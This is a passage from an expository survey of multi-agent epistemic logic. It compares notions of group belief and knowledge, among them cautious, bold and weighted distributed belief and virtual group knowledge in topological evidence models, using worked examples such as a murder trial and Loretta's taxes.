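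Conflicts can also involve more than two people. Suppose a believes p, b believes p → q and c believes ¬q, and they have no other opinions about p and q. Any two of them can combine their beliefs consistently, but all three cannot. Agents a and b together believe p ∧ q, a and c believe p ∧ ¬q, and b and c believe ¬p ∧ ¬q. The group's cautious belief about p and q is that q implies p, since every pair rules out the case where q is true and p is false.

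Cautious belief is contradictory only if every member's own beliefs are. For knowledge it coincides with the standard notion, because reflexive arrows make the whole group consistent. But it loses both kinds of introspection, which standard distributed belief keeps. The model with s, t and u is a counterexample to negative introspection here too. For positive introspection, take three worlds with these arrows:

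| World | p | a's arrow leads to | b's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | true | v1 | v2 |
| v2 | true | v3 | v2 |
| v3 | false | v3 | v3 |

At v1 both agents believe p, so the group cautiously believes p. But b takes the world to be v2, where a believes ¬p and the group does not cautiously believe p. So at v1 the group cautiously believes p but does not cautiously believe that it does.

A language with standard distributed belief can define the cautious notion, because D_I ⊥ (where ⊥ is a contradiction) expresses that the members of I share no arrow. If a and b each have consistent beliefs, the pair cautiously believes whatever it distributively believes when D_ab ⊥ is false, and whatever both members believe when D_ab ⊥ is true. The cautious language cannot define distributed belief, so it is strictly less expressive. Lindqvist and colleagues prove this with two models. In the first,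 a and b each have an arrow from w to the same world u. In the second, a's arrow leads to u1 and b's to u2, which are exact copies of u. Every formula of the cautious language has the same truth value at w in both models, but D_ab ⊥ is false there in the first and true in the second. Adding a constant for each group I, true exactly where the members of I share no arrow, makes the two languages equally expressive. D_I φ is then equivalent to "the constant for I is true, or I cautiously believes φ".

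A theory of disagreement arguably doesn't need the lost expressive power. In the second model, a and b believe exactly the same formulas, yet standard distributed belief treats them as contradicting each other because their arrows end at different copies of one world. The intersection creates a conflict that no conversation would reveal, just as it could reveal facts that no conversation would in the case of knowledge. The cautious notion gives the same result in both models.

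*Variations on distributed belief* (Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes, 2024) adds a bold version, which requires only that some maximally consistent subgroup has distributed belief in φ. The two versions differ as sceptical and credulous reasoners do in logics for drawing conclusions from conflicting defaults. In the two-world case the group boldly believes p and boldly believes ¬p, so the axiom Bφ → ¬B¬φ still fails. But the group does not believe p ∧ ¬p, because B⊥ is never true, and so it cannot combine its beliefs. Bold belief satisfies group monotonicity, since any consistent subgroup lies inside some maximally consistent subgroup of a larger group. It is a useful record of the positions available within a group, but a poor guide to action for a group that must choose between p and ¬p.

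### Weighing the conflicting beliefs

Cautious and bold belief do not distinguish strong beliefs from weak ones. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) instead give each agent a belief base, which is a list of the sentences the agent explicitly believes, each with a weight for its strength. To merge the bases, the group adds up the weights its members give each sentence. The implausibility of a state is the total weight of the sentences in the merged base that are false there. The group believes φ to degree at least k if φ is true at every state under consideration whose implausibility is at most k. In other words, φ still follows after the removal of any information of total weight k or less.

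In the two-world case, let a believe p with weight 3 and b believe ¬p with weight 1. The world where p is true has implausibility 1, because b's belief is false there, and the other world has implausibility 3.

| Degree k | States with implausibility at most k | What the group believes to degree k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | everything |
| 1 or 2 | the one where p is true | p |
| 3 or more | both | neither p nor ¬p |

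Lorini and Rozplokhas keep the contradiction at degree 0 and use it to measure disagreement. The strength of the disagreement is the least weight that the group must remove to restore consistency, which is 1 here. If we take the group's beliefs to be those it holds at the lowest degree where some state remains, the pair believes p. If the weights were equal, the pair would suspend judgement, as it does under the cautious definition.

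Their own example is a committee of four that must decide whether a research project is fundable. All four believe that it is fundable if and only if the idea is innovative and the research team is strong. Ann believes that the idea is innovative and Cath that it is not. Bob believes that the team is strong and John that it is not. Every belief has weight 2. Ann and Bob together believe to degree 1 that the project is fundable, since the conclusion no longer follows if either of their opinions is removed. Cath and John believe to degree 3 that it is not, since either objection is enough by itself. The disagreement among all four has strength 4, because any consistent view must reject one opinion about the idea and one about the team.

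Group monotonicity holds at every degree, since a new member can only add weight. But the axioms for graded belief don't just combine those for distributed belief and those for strength, because one of them covers every way of dividing the removable weight among the members. One consequence is that if a believes φ to degree k and b believes ψ to degree m, the pair believes φ ∨ ψ to degree k + m + 1. A state where both are false must have implausibility at least k + 1 for a and m + 1 for b, which is k + m + 2 in total. Lorini and Rozplokhas prove the system sound and complete. Testing whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be done with memory polynomial in the formula's length and is as hard as any problem with that property. The basic logic of belief bases without weights has the same complexity.

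Adding weights assumes that the members are independent and count equally. If three members believe p because they read the same newspaper report, the merged base counts that report three times, because each weight represents only the strength of a belief, not its source.

### Plausible worlds and recent observations

*Simplicial Belief*, by Cachin, Lehnherr and Studer, uses geometric models in which each point is the local state of one agent and a world is a set of points. An agent cannot tell two worlds apart if they share one of that agent's points. A world where the agent has fewer points counts as more plausible, and the agent believes whatever is true at the most plausible of the worlds they cannot rule out. For groups, the paper only suggests, as future work, ranking worlds by the smallest number of points that any member has there. To reproduce the two-world case, let a have one point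 at w1 and two at w2, and let b have two at w1 and one at w2, with one point of each agent common to both worlds. Then a believes p and b believes ¬p. The smallest number is 1 at both worlds, so the group finds them equally plausible and suspends judgement on p.

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, study planning by several agents in a changing environment. Each agent believes that things are still as they last saw them unless they have evidence of a change. Suppose agent a looks into a box and sees the number 2. Someone secretly subtracts 1, and then agent b looks and sees 1. Now a believes that the number is 2, and b believes that it is 1. Earlier proposals typically settle such conflicts by ranking agents or propositions. Hu and colleagues instead pool the members' observations and use the latest one for each quantity. The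 pair therefore believes that the number is 1, whereas the cautious definition would yield only "1 or 2".

This kind of group belief satisfies KD45, including consistency, but not group monotonicity, because a believes that the number is 2 and the group does not. A group belief can still be false, for example if the number changes again when nobody is looking. The method assumes that observations are accurate when the agents make them. Two members who look at the same time therefore see the same number, and every conflict comes from a change that one of them missed.

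### Why the grounds matter

When a believes p and b believes ¬p, any consistent group belief that is closed under conjunction must leave out at least one of the two. The belief arrows alone do not determine which one. Suppose p is the proposition that a coin landed heads, and one agent saw it land while the other guessed. The same two-world model can represent the case where a saw the coin and the case where b did, so any group belief calculated from the arrows is the same in both. The group should side with whoever saw the coin, which requires information about what each belief is based on.

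The box example works because the members first pool their observations and then form a joint belief. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes do the same with evidence in general, including evidence that may be misleading. What they call virtual group belief is what the members' combined evidence supports, and it never contradicts what the members know between them.

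## Pooling the members' evidence: virtual group knowledge and belief

Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes derive knowledge and belief from evidence, first for single agents and then for groups. In their models, a piece of evidence is the set of possible worlds where it is true, an idea that goes back to the evidence models Johan van Benthem and Eric Pacuit introduced in 2011. "Evidence" has a wider meaning here than it usually has in philosophy, and includes default assumptions and biases as well as observations and testimony. Evidence may be false, and two pieces may contradict each other.

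Their main example is a murder trial in which Daisy has been killed and her husband Charles is the accused. The evidence bears on whether he killed her and whether he intended to. Killing and intent to kill each count as a crime here, so Charles is innocent only if he neither killed Daisy nor meant to. Let P be the proposition that he is guilty.

| World | Charles killed Daisy | Charles intended to kill her | P |
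|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | no | true |
| w2 (actual) | yes | yes | true |
| w3 | no | no | false |
| w4 | no | yes | true |

### What one agent's evidence supports

Alice, who leads the jury, has heard two witnesses. A colleague of Charles testified that Charles had asked at work about collecting life insurance after a sudden death, days before Daisy died and a week after he had insured her life. We represent this evidence of intent by the set {w2, w4}. Charles's friend Ed testified that he and Charles were at home watching television at the time of the killing. We represent this evidence that Charles did not kill Daisy by the set {w3, w4}. At w2 the colleague's evidence is true and Ed is lying.

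Alice can build further evidence from these two pieces. If she accepts both, she arrives at {w4}, where Charles intended to kill Daisy but did not do it. If she accepts only that at least one of them is true, she arrives at {w2, w3, w4}. To collect everything an agent can build in this way, we close her basic evidence under finite intersections ("both") and arbitrary unions ("at least one"), and add the empty set and the set X of all worlds. The result is a topology, and its members are known as open sets. Alice's topology τ_a has six:

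∅, {w4}, {w2, w4}, {w3, w4}, {w2, w3, w4}, X

The non-empty open sets are her soft evidence. X itself is trivial evidence that rules nothing out.

Two operations on sets of worlds describe how evidence bears on a proposition Q:

- The interior of Q, written Int_a(Q), is the largest open set inside Q. It contains w exactly when Alice has evidence that is true at w and entails Q.
- The closure of Q, written Cl_a(Q), contains w exactly when every open set that contains w overlaps Q. At such a world none of Alice's true evidence rules Q out.

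Closure is the dual of interior, meaning that a world is in the closure of Q if and only if it is not in the interior of ¬Q. A set is dense if its closure is X, or equivalently if it overlaps every non-empty open set. In the example, Int_a(P) is {w2, w4}, the largest open set inside P. It is dense because every non-empty open set in τ_a contains w4.

Agents also have hard evidence, which is certain to be true. We model it by a partition Π_a of X into cells, as in the S5 models of knowledge. The cell Π_a(w) contains the worlds that a cannot rule out with certainty at w. Every cell must be an open set, so that hard evidence also counts as evidence. In the murder trial nobody can rule out any world with certainty, so every agent's only cell is X.

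A model with several agents needs partitions, though a single-agent model does not. Dos Santos Gomes (2025) explains why in *Virtual Group Knowledge on Topological Evidence Models*, the master's thesis behind the paper. If beliefs depended only on a topology over all of X, each agent's beliefs would be the same at every world, so all the agents' beliefs would be common knowledge. With partitions, an agent's beliefs can vary from cell to cell, and others may not know which cell she is in.

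A topological evidence model consists of a set X of worlds, a partition and a topology for each agent, and a valuation that specifies which atoms are true at each world.

### Justification, belief and knowledge

A justification is a piece of evidence that none of the agent's other evidence contradicts. Formally, an open set U is a justification at w if Cl_a(U) ⊇ Π_a(w), in which case U is locally dense at w. This means that U overlaps every non-empty open set inside the agent's cell. We can now define four operators:

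| Formula | True at w if and only if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| [∀]_a Q | Π_a(w) ⊆ Q | a's hard evidence entails Q |
| □_a Q | w ∈ Int_a(Q) | a has true evidence for Q |
| B_a Q | some justification U at w satisfies U ⊆ Q | a believes Q |
| K_a Q | some justification U at w satisfies w ∈ U ⊆ Q | a knows Q |

An agent believes what she has a justification for and knows what she has a true justification for. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes call this knowledge fallible, in contrast to the infallible knowledge that hard evidence provides. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues proved for single agents that an agent believes Q exactly when she can strengthen any evidence she has into evidence for Q.

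In Alice's case every non-empty open set contains w4, so any two of them overlap and all of them are justifications. One of them, {w2, w4}, lies inside P, so she believes that Charles is guilty at every world. She knows it only where a justification for it is true:

K_a(P) = {w2, w4}

At w3 her belief in his guilt is false. At w1 it is true, but she does not know it, because her belief rests on false evidence that Charles intended to kill Daisy. At w2 she knows that he is guilty, but she also falsely believes that he did not kill Daisy, because her strongest justification is {w4}. This false belief does not undermine her knowledge, since the colleague's testimony is true and is enough to establish guilt without Ed's.

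The first two operators are enough to define the other two. Writing ◇_a for ¬□_a¬, which corresponds to closure, we have:

- B_a Q ↔ [∀]_a ◇_a □_a Q
- K_a Q ↔ □_a Q ∧ B_a Q

To prove the first identity, suppose that Q contains a justification U. The interior of Q also contains U, so the interior overlaps everything that U overlaps and is itself a justification. The agent therefore believes Q at w exactly when Int_a(Q) is locally dense at w, meaning that Π_a(w) ⊆ Cl_a(Int_a(Q)). This is [∀]_a ◇_a □_a Q written in terms of sets.

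The right-to-left direction of the second identity is less obvious. Suppose that a has true evidence e for Q and also believes Q on the basis of a justification U. Other evidence may contradict e, and U may be false. But the union of e and U is open, lies inside Q, is true at w because e is, and overlaps everything that U overlaps. The union is therefore a true justification for Q, so a knows Q.

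These definitions satisfy all of Stalnaker's axioms. An agent's beliefs are consistent even when her evidence is contradictory. If U were a justification for Q and V a justification for ¬Q, the part of V inside her cell would be a non-empty open set, so U would overlap it. This is impossible because Q and ¬Q have no worlds in common. To show that full belief holds, let U be a justification for Q at w, and consider only the part of U inside the agent's cell. At every world in that part, U is a true justification for Q, so the agent knows Q there. This part is therefore a justification for K_a Q, so she believes that she knows Q.

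Positive introspection holds because knowledge is an interior operator. The open sets that are locally dense at each of their own worlds, together with the empty set, form another topology, the dense-open topology. An agent knows Q exactly at the worlds in the interior of Q in this topology. Taking the interior a second time changes nothing, so an agent who knows Q knows that she knows it.

Van Benthem and Pacuit's original definition of belief did not guarantee consistency. It starts from collections of basic evidence in which any finitely many pieces are true together at some world. The agent believes whatever follows from every such maximal collection. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues give an example of inconsistent belief in which the worlds are the natural numbers and the agent has the evidence "at least n" for every n. Any finite number of these pieces can be true together, so the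 only maximal collection contains all of them. No number satisfies them all, so under the original definition she believes every proposition, including contradictions. Under the topological definition she believes "at least n" for each n but never believes a contradiction. Her beliefs still cannot all be true together, although any finite number of them can. When there are only finitely many pieces of basic evidence, the two definitions agree, so the original one is a quick way to calculate beliefs in small models.

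Fallible knowledge can be lost when new evidence arrives, even if the new evidence is true. The philosopher Peter Klein gives the example of Loretta, who works out her taxes carefully and concludes, correctly, that she owes $500. She asks her accountant to check, and trusts that his reply will be accurate. He means to write that her return contains no errors but leaves out the word "no". Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues use three worlds to model the story:

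- At x1, the actual world, she owes $500 and the reply is inaccurate.
- At x2 she owes $500 and the reply is accurate.
- At x3 she does not owe $500 and the reply is accurate.

Her calculation is the set {x1, x2} and her trust in the accountant is {x2, x3}. Every non-empty open set contains x2, so all of them are justifications, and at x1 she knows that she owes $500. The letter adds {x1, x3}, the evidence that either the reply is inaccurate or she does not owe $500. This is true at x1, but together with her trust in the accountant it gives {x3}, which contradicts her calculation. She no longer believes that she owes $500, so she no longer knows it.

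### From members to groups

To define a group's knowledge and belief, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes pool all the hard and soft evidence that its members have. The group's hard evidence at w is the intersection of the members' cells:

Π_I(w) = the intersection of Π_i(w) for all i in I

The group's topology τ_I, the join of the members' topologies, is the smallest topology that contains all of them. We can build it by intersecting one open set from each member in every possible way, and then taking unions of the results. The group operators [∀]_I, □_I, B_I and K_I have the same definitions as the individual ones, with Π_I and τ_I in place of Π_a and τ_a. Written out for knowledge and belief:

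- B_I Q is true at w if and only if some U in τ_I satisfies U ⊆ Q and Cl_I(U) ⊇ Π_I(w).
- K_I Q is true at w if and only if some U in τ_I satisfies w ∈ U ⊆ Q and Cl_I(U) ⊇ Π_I(w).

They call these notions virtual group belief and virtual group knowledge, because no member needs to have the belief or the knowledge yet.

Each group cell is an intersection of finitely many open sets, so it is open in τ_I. The group's partition and topology therefore meet the same condition as a single agent's, and everything we have proved for one agent also holds for a group, including the two identities with I in place of a. Group belief is always consistent, unlike standard distributed belief. Group knowledge and belief satisfy all of Stalnaker's axioms, whereas distributed knowledge among Stalnaker's agents can violate the characteristic axiom of S4.2.

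The models also distinguish between the two coin-toss cases that belief arrows could not tell apart. Suppose the coin lands heads, a believes heads and b believes tails. If a saw the coin, and we treat seeing as hard evidence, a's cell contains only the heads world. So does the group's cell, and the group knows that the coin landed heads. If both agents merely guessed, a has the soft evidence "heads" and b has the soft evidence "tails", and neither can rule out either world. The group's two pieces of evidence then contradict each other, and only the trivial set X overlaps both, so the group suspends judgement.

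Pooled evidence obeys group monotonicity, as distributed knowledge does. If I is part of J, every open set in τ_I is also in τ_J, so □_I Q implies □_J Q. The operator [∀]_I is distributed knowledge for S5 agents, so it is monotone too. Both operators are also distributed. At w, the group has true evidence for Q if and only if each member i has true evidence for some proposition Q_i such that the Q_i together entail Q. The same holds for hard evidence.

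### Alice and Bob compare notes

Bob, the detective on the case, has two pieces of evidence that the jury never heard because the court ruled them inadmissible. A witness who was drunk at the time told the police that he saw Charles kill Daisy. This supports {w1, w2}, and it is true. Charles gave the police love letters to Daisy, supposedly written over more than ten years, to show that he did not intend to kill her. They support {w1, w3}, but he had forged them all in the past week. Bob does not know what the witnesses said in court.

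Bob's topology τ_b has the same structure as Alice's, with w1 in the role of w4:

∅, {w1}, {w1, w2}, {w1, w3}, {w1, w2, w3}, X

Every non-empty open set contains w1, so all of them are justifications. The interior of P is {w1, w2}, and so:

K_b(P) = {w1, w2}

So at w2, Alice and Bob both know that Charles is guilty. Alice knows that he intended to kill Daisy but falsely believes that he did not kill her. Bob knows that he killed her but falsely believes that he did not intend to.

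To find the evidence of the pair, A = {a, b}, we intersect their basic evidence:

| | Witness: he killed her {w1, w2} | Letters: he had no intent {w1, w3} |
|---|---|---|
| **Colleague: he had intent {w2, w4}** | {w2} | ∅ |
| **Ed: he did not kill her {w3, w4}** | ∅ | {w3} |

Alice could already derive {w4} from her own evidence, and Bob could derive {w1} from his. So each of the four worlds is an open set by itself, and since unions of open sets are open, every set of worlds is open (the discrete topology). A dense set must overlap {w1}, {w2}, {w3} and {w4}, so it must contain all four worlds, which makes X the only dense set. The pair therefore believes only what is true at every world.

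Here are the worlds where each attitude to P holds:

| | Alice | Bob | Alice and Bob together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True evidence for P (□) | {w2, w4} | {w1, w2} | {w1, w2, w4} |
| Belief in P (B) | X | X | ∅ |
| Knowledge of P (K) | {w2, w4} | {w1, w2} | ∅ |

At w2 the pair has true evidence that Charles is guilty, but it neither knows nor believes that he is, and it doesn't believe that he is innocent either. It doesn't believe that he is guilty because {w3}, the combination of Ed's alibi and the letters, contradicts all the evidence for his guilt. Neither piece by itself is evidence of innocence, since the alibi has no bearing on intent and the letters have no bearing on the killing, but together they support a complete story in which Charles is innocent.

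Van Benthem and Pacuit's definition gives the same result because the model is finite. The four pieces of basic evidence have four maximal consistent collections: the colleague with Ed, the colleague with the drunk witness, the letters with the drunk witness, and the letters with Ed. The first three imply that Charles is guilty and the last implies that he is innocent, so the pair has no belief about his guilt.

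Pooling beliefs instead of evidence would give a different result. Alice's strongest belief is {w4} and Bob's is {w1}. These contradict each other, so Alice alone and Bob alone are the maximally consistent subgroups that Lindqvist and colleagues use to define cautious belief. Each of them believes that Charles is guilty, so the pair cautiously believes it too. Cautious belief therefore reflects their agreement that Charles is guilty but not the conflict between their reasons.

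The pair's doubt depends on treating all evidence alike, so a lying friend, a drunk witness and forged letters count for as much as the colleague's testimony. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues acknowledge that their models have no measure of reliability, and suggest adding probabilities or a ranking of sources. If Alice and Bob had good reason to trust the colleague more than Ed or the letters, a model with such a ranking might let them keep believing that Charles is guilty.

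### Why a group can know less than its members

Group monotonicity therefore fails for K and B. Alice knows that Charles is guilty, but the group that contains her does not. A group may not even believe what all its members know, since K_a P ∧ K_b P does not imply B_A P. Some logicians object to the definition for this reason, while Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes defend it as realistic. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues had already suggested giving up "the dogma that groups are always wiser than their members". Without group monotonicity, the logic needs weaker axioms to connect the group's knowledge with that of its members.

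Enlarging a group affects its beliefs in three ways:

- The group has more open sets, so it has more candidates for a justification.
- Its cells may shrink, which leaves fewer worlds where a justification could meet opposition.
- Within a cell there may be more evidence that a justification must not contradict.

The first two can only add beliefs, while the third can remove them. The evidence operators □ and [∀] are monotone because their definitions don't require a piece of evidence to be compatible with the rest.

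A belief that every member shares can disappear in an even simpler model. In dos Santos Gomes's example, a teacher cancels class if the day is rainy or sunny, but not if it is grey. Alice's weather app predicts rain and Bob's predicts sun, and both consider a grey day the next most likely. Alice's basic evidence is {rainy} and {rainy, grey}, and Bob's is {sunny} and {sunny, grey}. Both believe that the teacher will cancel class. When they pool their evidence, {rainy, grey} and {sunny, grey} intersect in {grey}. Each kind of weather is now an open set by itself, so the pair has no belief about whether there will be a class. If the day turns out rainy, Alice knew that there would be no class, and Bob had a true belief that was not knowledge.

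A group can fail to know something that one member knows, even if the other members have only true evidence. In a two-agent version of Loretta's story, Loretta has her calculation and her trust in the accountant, and her husband has only the letter. His evidence is true, and she knows that she owes $500. But the couple's combined evidence is exactly what Loretta had after reading the letter, so the couple does not believe that she owes $500. This can happen only if someone in the group has false evidence, and here that is Loretta, who trusts the accountant's reply. If all the members' evidence at a world is true there, every piece of it contains that world, so no piece contradicts another and every member's knowledge carries over to the group.

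Pooling can also turn a shared false belief into knowledge of the truth. In an example from Dos Santos Gomes, two colleagues, c and d, are working late, and whoever leaves last must switch on the alarm. When d turns off some machines, c hears a beep, takes it for the alarm and leaves in a hurry without turning off the lights. Later d sees the lights, assumes that c is still there and will set the alarm, and goes home. There are three worlds: u1, where d set the alarm; u2, the actual world, where nobody did; and u3, where c did.

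| Agent | Cell at u2 | Soft evidence in that cell | Believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | {u1, u2} | {u1} | d set the alarm |
| d | {u2, u3} | {u3} | c set the alarm |
| c and d together | {u2} | none beyond the cell itself | nobody set the alarm |

Each is certain of not having set the alarm and believes that the other did. Their cells intersect in {u2}, so the pair knows with certainty that the alarm is off, although both believe it is on.

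## Testing the definition against communication

Group monotonicity is the main axiom of distributed knowledge, so a notion of group knowledge that violates it needs a defence. The first logicians to work on groups in topological evidence models mostly tried to avoid the violation. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes accept the violation because they want group knowledge to be what the members would know after sharing their evidence.

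### The objection

*Topological Models for Group Knowledge and Belief* (Ramírez Abarca, 2015) gives a two-world counterexample to monotonicity. Let p be true at s and false at t. Agent a has the evidence {s}, agent b has the evidence {t}, and neither has hard evidence that rules out a world. Nothing in a's evidence contradicts {s}, so a knows p at s. When they pool their evidence, {s} and {t} contradict each other, so the pair does not know p.

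Ramírez Abarca holds that any account of distributed knowledge should satisfy the axiom K_iφ → Dφ, and restores it by changing the conditions for individual knowledge. The models add a topology of "learnable" evidence, which includes everyone's evidence and possibly more. An agent's justification must now overlap all the learnable evidence in her cell, including evidence that only others have. In the two-world model, {s} does not overlap {t}, so agent a no longer knows p. In the courtroom model, every set of worlds becomes learnable evidence, so Alice and Bob know only what is true at all four worlds.

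The resulting logic is sound and weakly complete with S4 for each K_i, S4.2 for D, K_iφ → Dφ, and one unfamiliar axiom:

¬K_i¬K_iφ → K_i¬D¬φ

The left side is Stalnaker's definition of belief. The axiom has a consequence that seems too strong:

1. Suppose i believes φ. The axiom gives K_i¬D¬φ, and since knowledge is true, ¬D¬φ.
2. Suppose another member j knows ¬φ. Then K_jψ → Dψ, with ¬φ for ψ, gives D¬φ, which contradicts step 1.

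So no member can be wrong, in this sense of belief, about anything another member knows. A customer could not believe that a shop is open while the owner knows it is closed. Fernández González (2018), in *Generic Models for Topological Evidence Logics*, raises the related objection that one agent's knowledge comes to depend on another's evidence, which makes it unclear how to remove distributed knowledge from the models and study each agent's private knowledge alone.

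Fernández González illustrates the loss of monotonicity with an example from Aybüke Özgün's dissertation, *Evidence in Epistemic Logic* (2017), and adds a story with the same structure as the one about Loretta and her husband. Hana and Jonathan have each told Morwenna that they will go to a party, and Hana does go. Dean has true evidence that at most one of them will go, but it defeats Morwenna's knowledge that Hana is there.

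Fernández González considers accepting this result, since fallible knowledge is supposed to be vulnerable to new evidence, but has two reservations. The logic seemed to have no axioms connecting the group's knowledge with its members' knowledge, which would be "rather strange". The definition also seemed to describe a group's implicit evidence instead of its implicit knowledge. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes have since answered the first reservation by finding such axioms. They list Özgün among those who object to the loss of monotonicity, but her position may be more nuanced. Dos Santos Gomes also cites Özgün's dissertation when describing group knowledge as a group's "epistemic potential", a reading that favours the non-monotonic definition.

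### Topological distributed knowledge

The remedy that Fernández González proposes leaves individual knowledge as it was and changes the group's. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González, in *Topological Evidence Logics*, develop it further, which makes Baltag a co-author of both rival definitions. They start from each member's dense-open topology (her locally dense open sets):

D_I Q is true at w if and only if there are sets U_i, one from each member i's dense-open topology, that all contain w and whose intersection lies inside Q.

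The two definitions require justification at different stages. For K_I, each member contributes any evidence she has, and the combined evidence must be a justification for the group. For D_I, each member contributes a justification, and the combination need only be true evidence for Q, so other combinations of the members' evidence may contradict it.

Each member i knows that the actual world is in U_i. So D_I Q is true exactly when each member i knows some proposition Q_i and these propositions together entail Q. Monotonicity follows because, if one member knows Q, the others can contribute the trivial proposition X.

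In the courtroom model, all of Alice's and Bob's evidence is justification, so their dense-open topologies are the same as τ_a and τ_b. At w2, Alice can contribute {w2, w4}, that Charles intended to kill Daisy, and Bob can contribute {w1, w2}, that Charles did kill her. The intersection is {w2}, which lies inside P, so D_A(P) is true at w2. K_A(P) is false there, because {w3} is also among the pair's evidence. D_A(P) is true at exactly w1, w2 and w4, the worlds where the pair has true evidence for P. In general, D_I Q implies □_I Q, since all justifications are evidence.

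D_I can also leave out things that a group would learn by pooling its evidence. Suppose a painting is missing and the thief is Wendy, Xavier or Yusuf. Agent a has a witness who names Yusuf. Agent b has one witness who names Wendy and another who says it was not Wendy. Neither agent can rule anyone out with certainty. In fact, Wendy did it.

| | Evidence | What they know if Wendy did it |
|---|---|---|
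| a | {Yusuf} | nothing beyond the trivial |
| b | {Wendy}, {Xavier, Yusuf} | nothing beyond the trivial |
| a and b together | all of the above | Xavier did not do it |

The set {Wendy, Yusuf} is a union of two pieces of the pair's evidence. It overlaps each of the other pieces and contains the actual world, so the pair has virtual knowledge that Xavier is innocent. But neither member knows anything substantial at that world, so combining what they know gives them no substantial distributed knowledge (D_A). Virtual knowledge therefore doesn't imply distributed knowledge, and the converse also fails.

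The logic of D has the S4.2 axioms for each K_i, the S4 axioms for D, and K_iφ → Dφ. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González prove it sound and complete for two agents and say that the extension to any finite number is straightforward. The proof faces the same obstacle as the one for distributed belief, and unravelling again removes it. The worlds become paths of arrows labelled 1, 2 or D, and a set is open for an agent exactly when no arrow with her own label or D leads out of it. The two agents then share only the D arrows. Unravelling destroys confluence, which a relational model needs for S4.2, because two branches of a tree never meet again. The loss does not matter in a topological model, where an agent knows φ at a path if some locally dense open set around that path lies inside φ. Since the original relations are confluent, such a set can be constructed whenever K_iφ should be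 true.

Distributed knowledge D_I satisfies S4 but not S4.2, so it has no corresponding notion of belief. The five-world Kripke model that showed the failure of S4.2 becomes a topological model if we let a set be open when no arrow leads out of it. Virtual group knowledge satisfies S4.2 but is not monotonic.

### Sharing all the evidence

To decide between the two notions, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes describe an event in which the members of a group share everything they have. For a model M and a group I, the updated model M(share_I) has the same worlds and the same valuation as M. The agents' evidence changes as follows:

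| | Partition after sharing | Topology after sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Member i of I | Π_I | τ_I |
| Outsider j | Π_j | τ_j |

The event is the evidence counterpart of what Ågotnes and Wáng call resolution. As in resolution, outsiders notice that the members share evidence but don't learn what that evidence is.

The central result is that each member's attitudes after sharing are the same as the group's attitudes before. For every set of worlds Q, every group I and every member i of I:

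- [∀]_i Q in M(share_I) is the same set of worlds as [∀]_I Q in M.
- □_i Q in M(share_I) is the same set as □_I Q in M.
- B_i Q in M(share_I) is the same set as B_I Q in M.
- K_i Q in M(share_I) is the same set as K_I Q in M.

The proof is immediate because the four operators depend only on a partition and a topology, and after sharing, each member has the group's partition and topology. In the courtroom case, once Alice and Bob have compared all their evidence, neither believes that Charles is guilty.

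Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González similarly introduce distributed knowledge as whatever would become known if all the agents shared their information. For fallible agents who share all their evidence, that description fits K_I, not D_I. D_A(P) is true at w2, but Alice and Bob know less about Charles's guilt after talking than before.

### Why not share only knowledge?

A defender of D_I could reply that Alice and Bob shared too much. If they had shared only what they knew, they would have concluded that Charles is guilty. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González think of distributed knowledge this way, following Halpern and Moses, who describe it as the knowledge of a fictitious "wise man" who knows exactly what each agent knows. In a short summary of the same work, *Multi-Agent Topological Evidence Logics*, they add that they treat the members' knowledge as indefeasible.

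Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes answer that fallible agents cannot share only what they know, because they cannot tell it apart from their other beliefs. By the full belief axiom, an agent who believes something also believes that she knows it. If we ask Alice at w2 what she knows, she will sincerely say that Charles intended to kill Daisy and that he did not kill her. Bob will say that Charles killed her and that he did not intend to. These four statements correspond to the sets {w2, w4}, {w3, w4}, {w1, w2} and {w1, w3}, which are exactly the pieces of evidence the two agents started with, so they share all their evidence even when they try to share only their knowledge.

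The wise man must therefore know which two of the four statements express knowledge, and neither Alice nor Bob can tell him. Alice's evidence is the same at all four worlds, so she cannot tell that Ed is lying and the colleague is not. D_I is still coherent, since it describes what follows from everything the members in fact know. But applying it to Alice and Bob requires information about the case that they do not have.

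The difficulty does not arise in S5, where agents have negative introspection. They can tell what they know from what they don't, so they can share their knowledge and nothing else. The two definitions also agree in S5, and can differ only when agents have soft evidence. If the agents have only hard evidence, every open set is a union of cells and is locally dense at each of its worlds, so K_I and D_I both coincide with [∀]_I, the standard distributed knowledge.

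Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes also argue more generally that fallible group knowledge must violate monotonicity. Belief revision theorists widely accept that an agent may have to give up a belief when she learns more. Fallible knowledge requires belief, so she can lose it in the same way, including when she learns evidence from another member of the group. If group knowledge is what the members would know after sharing their evidence, then the group can lack knowledge that a member has. This is a strong argument against requiring K_I to be monotonic. It doesn't show that every useful notion of group knowledge is non-monotonic, because D_I does not describe the result of a conversation.

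### What the reply assumes

The theorem follows so directly from the definition of sharing that its philosophical significance depends on whether groups share evidence in the way the definition describes. One assumption is that members share their false evidence along with their true evidence. This seems right for agents who can't tell which evidence is false. The result needs this assumption, because a member's knowledge always carries over to the group if all the evidence is true.

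The assumption that sharing is total is more open to question. Suppose that Alice tells Bob only about the colleague and Bob tells Alice only about the drunk witness, since each wants to explain why Charles is guilty. Each keeps their own evidence and gains one new piece:

| | Evidence after the partial exchange | Justification for P that is true at w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | {w2, w4}, {w3, w4}, {w1, w2} | {w2, w4} |
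| Bob | {w1, w2}, {w1, w3}, {w2, w4} | {w1, w2} |

Combining Alice's new evidence with the colleague's testimony gives {w2}, and she already had {w4}. Every non-empty open set in her new topology contains w2 or w4, so {w2, w4} is still a justification. She still knows that Charles is guilty, and she no longer believes the falsehood that he did not kill Daisy. By the same reasoning, Bob still knows that Charles is guilty and gives up his false belief about intent. At w2, both are better off than if they had shared everything.

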